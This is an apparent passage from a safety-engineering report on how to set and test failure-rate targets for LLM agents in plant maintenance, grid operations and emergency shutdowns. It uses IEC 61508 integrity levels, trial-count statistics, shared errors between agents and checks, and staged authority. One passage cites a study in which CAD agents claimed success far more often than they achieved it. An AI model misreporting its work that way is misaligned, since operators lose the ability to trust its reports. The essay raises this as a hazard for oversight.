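| Maintenance advice | Missed fault, then a breakdown | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Solar release | Brief voltage excursion | 3 | 600 | 0.5% |
| Emergency shutdown | Explosion | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.05% |

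The maintenance agent reviews 2,000 alarms a year, of which 100 come before a real breakdown. It needs one limit on how often it dismisses a real warning and another on how often it accepts a false one, because an agent that dismissed every alarm would be right 95% of the time and miss all 100 breakdowns.

In the solar example, the operator gets 6,000 release requests a year, and 600 of them would break the voltage limit if granted. Allowing three excursions a year means a failure rate of 0.5% per unsafe request, or 0.05% per request overall. The rate per unsafe request is the better one to require, because a test made up of everyday requests would contain few unsafe ones. The ordinary check in Xia's simulation approved 3% of unsafe requests even with accurate data. On 600 requests like those, it would cause 18 excursions a year, six times the number allowed, although all of them would be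 small.

The plant in the last row needs an emergency shutdown once every five years on average, and its owner accepts an explosion at most once in 10,000 years. Dividing 0.0001 by 0.2 gives 0.0005, or one failure in 2,000 demands.

F covers every cause of the event, so if F is three excursions a year and worn equipment already causes one, the agent can cause at most two. A company that runs the same agent on 50 lines should also set an F for all 50 together, because one bad update could affect every line on the same day.

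### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A safety function is a specific protective action, such as closing a feed valve when the pressure passes a limit. If the function acts only occasionally, its level depends on the chance of failure per demand. If it acts often or continuously, its level depends on the number of dangerous failures per hour. Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation*, which reproduces the standard-setters' explanation, puts the boundary at one demand a year. A function is also measured per hour if demands come more than twice as often as its proof tests, the periodic tests for hidden faults.

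| Level | Occasional use: failures per demand | Continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Continuous use: average years between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 |

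The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the bands for occasional use, and PR electronics, an equipment vendor, gives the hourly bands. The shutdown function in the example can fail at most 1 time in 2,000, so it needs SIL 3. The solar limit is outside the table. It allows three excursions a year, or one every 2,920 hours, which is more than 30 times the rate allowed by the loosest band.

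An operator should not assume that an agent can meet one of these levels. The levels apply to dedicated functions that engineers can specify completely, and engineers show that a function meets a level partly by calculating from the known failure rates of its sensors, processors and valves. In the Association's example, a shutdown system with three pressure sensors, duplicated processors and two valves fails on about one demand in 780, which is SIL 2. The figure worsens to one in 295 when the calculation allows for proof tests that miss some hidden faults.

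Nobody has comparable figures for a language model. The calculation assumes that parts wear out and that tests reveal the worn ones, but a language model's errors come from its training and inputs. *Control systems*, from the UK safety regulator HSE, notes that the standard sets stricter requirements for components whose behaviour is not well defined. The security agencies also advise keeping language models out of safety decisions.

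An agent therefore belongs with the ordinary controls, for which HSE accepts no claim better than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one failure every 11 years. Brown explains that this limit stops owners from claiming unrealistic reliability for their control system and then fitting a weaker safety system behind it. Calling the agent a minor safeguard would not free owners from HSE's expectations either. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* sets expectations even for functions that reduce a risk tenfold or less, which is below SIL 1.

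An agent can also weaken a plant's protection without touching the safety system. Suppose its bad commands cause one extra emergency a year in the example plant. Demands on the shutdown system rise from 0.2 to 1.2 a year, and a system that fails once in 2,000 demands then allows 0.0006 explosions a year, six times the tolerable number. At more than one demand a year, the standard would also judge the shutdown system by its hourly failure rate.

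### How many trials support a claim

If an agent fails on a share p of demands, and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A failure-free test shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below p when this chance is at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. For the four limits in the first table, the numbers of failure-free trials required are about 60, 300, 600 and 6,000.

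The same reasoning gives the uncertainty of a finished test. The Claude models in Xia's simulation caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests with false telemetry. Xia reports an upper bound of 2.1% on the violation rate, from a two-sided 95% interval. That interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so the bound solves (1 − p)¹⁷⁴ = 0.025. The one-sided 95% bound is 1.7%. Very small tests show very little. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) points out that three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 29%.

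A good agent can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has a 22% chance of finishing without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. An operator can allow for one failure, but showing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 then takes about 4,700 trials, and the operator has to choose that number before the test starts. An operator that fixes each failure and reruns the same cases until all of them pass has shown very little about how the agent handles new cases.

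In simulation, finding enough different, realistic cases with known right answers is usually much harder than paying for the trials. Xia's agents cost between 0.2 and 7.8 US cents per request, so 3,000 trials with the most expensive setup would cost about $230. The agent's own reports cannot serve as the right answers, because they can be wrong. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents on computer-aided design. Those that made a single attempt without measuring the result reported finishing 153 times out of 156, but only 64% of those reports were right.

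### What breaks the calculation

**Repeated cases.** Xia's 174 results come from 29 different requests. If every version of a request had to give the same result, the test would amount to 29 trials and the upper bound would be 12%. That is the extreme assumption, and the effective number of trials is probably between 29 and 174. In *Done Is Not Correct*, agents wrongly reported success in 14.1% of 156 attempts. The 95% interval is 9.5% to 20.4% if the attempts are independent, but 5.8% to 24.4% if the calculation groups attempts at the same task. The wider interval is about what 54 independent attempts would give.

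Tests can miss failures if they don't represent the conditions the agent will face. An agent that always fails when a plant is on the wrong phase can still pass 3,000 trials that contain no such case. The operator needs to list the conditions it expects, including bad records, and run enough trials under each one. For the solar limit, this means 600 trials per condition.

**Changed conditions.** Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and found that test results can go out of date even when no one has declared a change to the system. A plant whose heat exchangers slowly clog has the same problem. They suggest assigning responsibility for the remaining uncertainty and setting conditions under which the evidence expires.

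A test result covers only the version tested, so frequent model updates can make the necessary testing infeasible, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains for self-driving cars. In the solar example, 600 unsafe requests take a year to arrive, so live testing alone will never finish if the provider replaces the model every four months.

The same work describes a partial remedy, a Bayesian calculation that combines test results with prior confidence in the system and may reduce the number of trials to a practical level. For an LLM agent, though, that confidence would usually come from the previous version, and a new version can fail on cases the old one handled.

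### When layers share errors

Since testing alone can seldom show a very low rate, designers put an action check behind the agent and multiply. If the agent is wrong on 2% of unsafe requests and the check misses 3% of errors, the combined rate is 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06%. This holds only if the check is no worse on the agent's errors than on any others. Otherwise, the earlier formula for human approval applies to the check too. With f as the agent's error rate, b as the share of its errors that also blind the check, and m as the check's ordinary miss rate, the combined rate is

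r = f × [b + (1 − b) × m]

If b is 0.2, r is 0.02 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03), or about 0.45%. That is more than seven times the independent figure and just within the solar limit.

| Share of the agent's errors that blind the check | Check misses 3% of other errors | Check misses 0.3% of other errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| 2% | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 0.45% | 0.40% |
| All | 2% | 2% |

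If the failure rate is 0.45%, making the check ten times as accurate barely lowers it, whereas reducing the shared errors tenfold cuts it to 0.10%. An operator with money for one improvement should usually buy separate meters rather than a better simulator.

The 61508 Association's valve example shows how strongly common-cause failures affect reliability. By its formulas and failure rates, one valve fails on about 0.95% of demands, and two fully independent valves would both fail on 0.012%. If a tenth of valve failures affect both valves at once, both fail on 0.105% of demands, and about nine tenths of that comes from the shared failures. The Association adds that engineers often choose a cautious value for the shared fraction without evaluating it properly.

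There is no standard value for the share of an agent's errors that a check will also miss, and it can be close to 1. Dip and colleagues had a language model judge answers using only the evidence the agent already had. Wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 71.7%, so the judge stopped about 3% of the errors. Buying the check from a different supplier doesn't guarantee that its failures will be independent of the agent's. Xia cites a 1986 experiment in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

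Adding a human approver who misses one error in ten would cut the failure rate from 0.45% to 0.045% if the approver's mistakes were unrelated to the others, but only to about 0.40% if the approver sees the same misleading data.

### Comparison with human operators

It may be odd to hold an agent to a target that no engineer could meet. When planning for control rooms, HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on one demand in 10. It says that one in 100 may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, but no better.

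An agent's 2% error rate is not directly comparable with these figures, though it seems better. The figures are round numbers for a person responding when a safety function depends on it, often with little time. An engineer handling a routine release request would presumably be wrong less than one time in ten. The agent's error rate also depends on the cases it is given. Xia's requests, for instance, all lie close to the voltage limit, where any decision-maker would make more mistakes.

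Fifty copies of one model can also all make the same mistake, whereas two engineers on different shifts will often make different ones. A fair comparison would give agents and the operators they would assist the same cases, data and time limit. DiagnosticIQ, the alarm test described earlier, came close, but none of its engineers specialised in fault detection.

The human figure also does not relax the requirements for safety work. If an owner claims that an alarm and the operator who answers it fail less than once in ten demands, HSE treats the pair as a safety system that needs SIL 1 or 2. An agent that took over the operator's part would have to meet the same requirement.

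### Why a time horizon does not settle it

A popular measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model succeeds at it 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Their tasks are mostly software work.

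We cannot infer how often the model fails on a five-minute task from its 50% success rate on 27-hour tasks. Of two models with the same horizon, one could fail on one short task in 50 and the other on one in 5,000. Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty in a control room. An engineer can decide on a solar release in minutes, but the decision is hard because the voltage estimate may be wrong.

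METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR publishes no time horizon at 99% success because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 1% of tasks are marked wrongly, even a perfect model scores only 99%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, so its published horizons are some evidence that failure rates are falling. How far benchmark horizons apply to ordinary work is disputed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that real research tasks remain much harder for models than the benchmarks suggest.

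### A staged route to authority

Since no single test is both realistic and safe, an operator can raise the agent's authority in stages. Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring minimum scores before an agent leaves a sandbox, and stricter ones as it gains autonomy. They also warn that developers can tune an agent to the scores, and that passing is necessary but not sufficient.

This is one possible plan for the solar release agent, built on the limit of 0.5%:

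| Stage | Advance when | Withdraw or go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | The agent approves none of 100 different unsafe requests and grants at least 80% of safe release | It approves any request that once damaged equipment |
| Simulation with injected faults | It approves none of 600 unsafe requests under each expected fault | It approves one; after the repair, the test restarts with new cases |
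| Running beside operators, without authority | In at least three months, it would have approved none of 150 unsafe requests | It proposes an unsafe release, or a fault appears that the simulation left out |
| Acting after approval | In a year, it proposes none of 600 unsafe releases, and approvers reject 90% of planted errors | It makes a third unsafe proposal within 12 months, or approvers reject under 80% of planted errors |
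| Limited independent action | Small releases cause at most one excursion in a year; the size limit may then rise | A third excursion occurs within 12 months, or any excursion exceeds the limit by more than 0.5% |

Replay is quick and uses real data, including its errors. However, the records cover only what followed from the operators' decisions. If the agent would have released twice as much as the operators did, someone has to simulate the outcome. The test program also has to hide everything recorded after the request, or the agent may read the answer.

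Simulation shows the effect of each decision and lets testers introduce faults that would be dangerous on a live line. The final tests can use a rig with real controllers attached, as the security agencies advise. This stage will be hard to pass. Xia's full independent check let through 12% of unsafe requests when a plant was on the wrong phase, so it would fail badly on its own.

For accidental faults, an operator could reasonably weight the result by how common the fault is. On the US feeder mentioned earlier, 9% of customers had disputed phases. If the same share of requests involved a wrong phase, the agent would let through about 1.1% of unsafe requests from those cases alone. That is twice the limit, so the records need correcting before the agent advances. This weighting does not suit attacks, because an attacker can make a rare condition common.

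Running the agent alongside the operators shows which faults occur and how often. Even if the agent approves none of 150 unsafe requests, that shows only that its failure rate is below 2%, so this stage mainly tests the assumptions behind the simulation. The following year, in which the agent's actions need approval, provides enough cases to test the 0.5% limit. An agent that makes one or two unsafe proposals in that year stays at that stage for another year.

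For the final stage, the operator can choose a withdrawal rule by how often it would withdraw a good agent or keep a bad one. A rule that withdraws the agent after three failures in a year would seldom stop a good agent and would usually stop a bad one, though possibly only after several months. With 600 unsafe requests a year, an agent that fails on 0.1% of them has about a 2% chance of reaching three failures, while an agent that fails on 1% has a 94% chance. The final stage involves fewer unsafe requests, so the rule will react more slowly there. That delay is tolerable if failures cause only brief excursions, but if one failure could injure somebody, the operator has to withdraw the agent after the first.

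The agent goes back to simulation after any change to the model, prompt, tools or records. Someone also needs the authority to withdraw it at night without asking the project team that installed it.

Operators who reach the last stage will have few examples to follow. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed agents in computer networks and IT operations, where a bad change is usually easier to reverse than in a plant. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change settings or act in a closed loop. They propose tying each level of autonomy to its own permitted tools, required evidence, independent checks and plan for undoing changes.

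### Are these targets attainable?

Many developers will object that such targets rule out nearly every agent. Few sites can assemble 6,000 independent, realistic emergencies, and the model will have changed before the testing is finished. Strict limits also make a plant less safe if they keep out an agent that would err less often than the engineer now making the decision.

The objection holds for broad claims. Richard and colleagues also conclude that existing methods cannot support a general claim that an agentic system will behave well. They find that narrower claims can be supported, such as one about a bounded task where a program enforces limits while the agent runs.

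Narrowing the agent's authority lets the operator accept a higher failure rate, which takes fewer trials to demonstrate. Suppose the solar agent may act alone only on releases below a certain size, and 60 of the 600 unsafe requests fall below it. The operator still tolerates three excursions, so the permitted failure rate rises from 0.5% to 5%, and the operator can demonstrate it with about 60 failure-free trials instead of 600. The agent can still prepare larger releases for an engineer. A program outside the agent has to enforce the size limit and a cap on the day's total, because small steps can add up to a large one, as happened with the drifting targets in the distillation column.

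Narrowing the agent's job gives up some of its value, since engineers keep the difficult requests and have to stay in practice. For most maintenance and grid work, that is a reasonable tradeoff. Where the engineer is demonstrably worse than the agent on the same cases, it is better to let the agent advise and add an independent safeguard, because the tolerable number of accidents does not rise when people also miss the target. Narrowing the job would not help with the emergency shutdown, which a pressure switch and a valve can perform with failure rates that engineers already know how to calculate.
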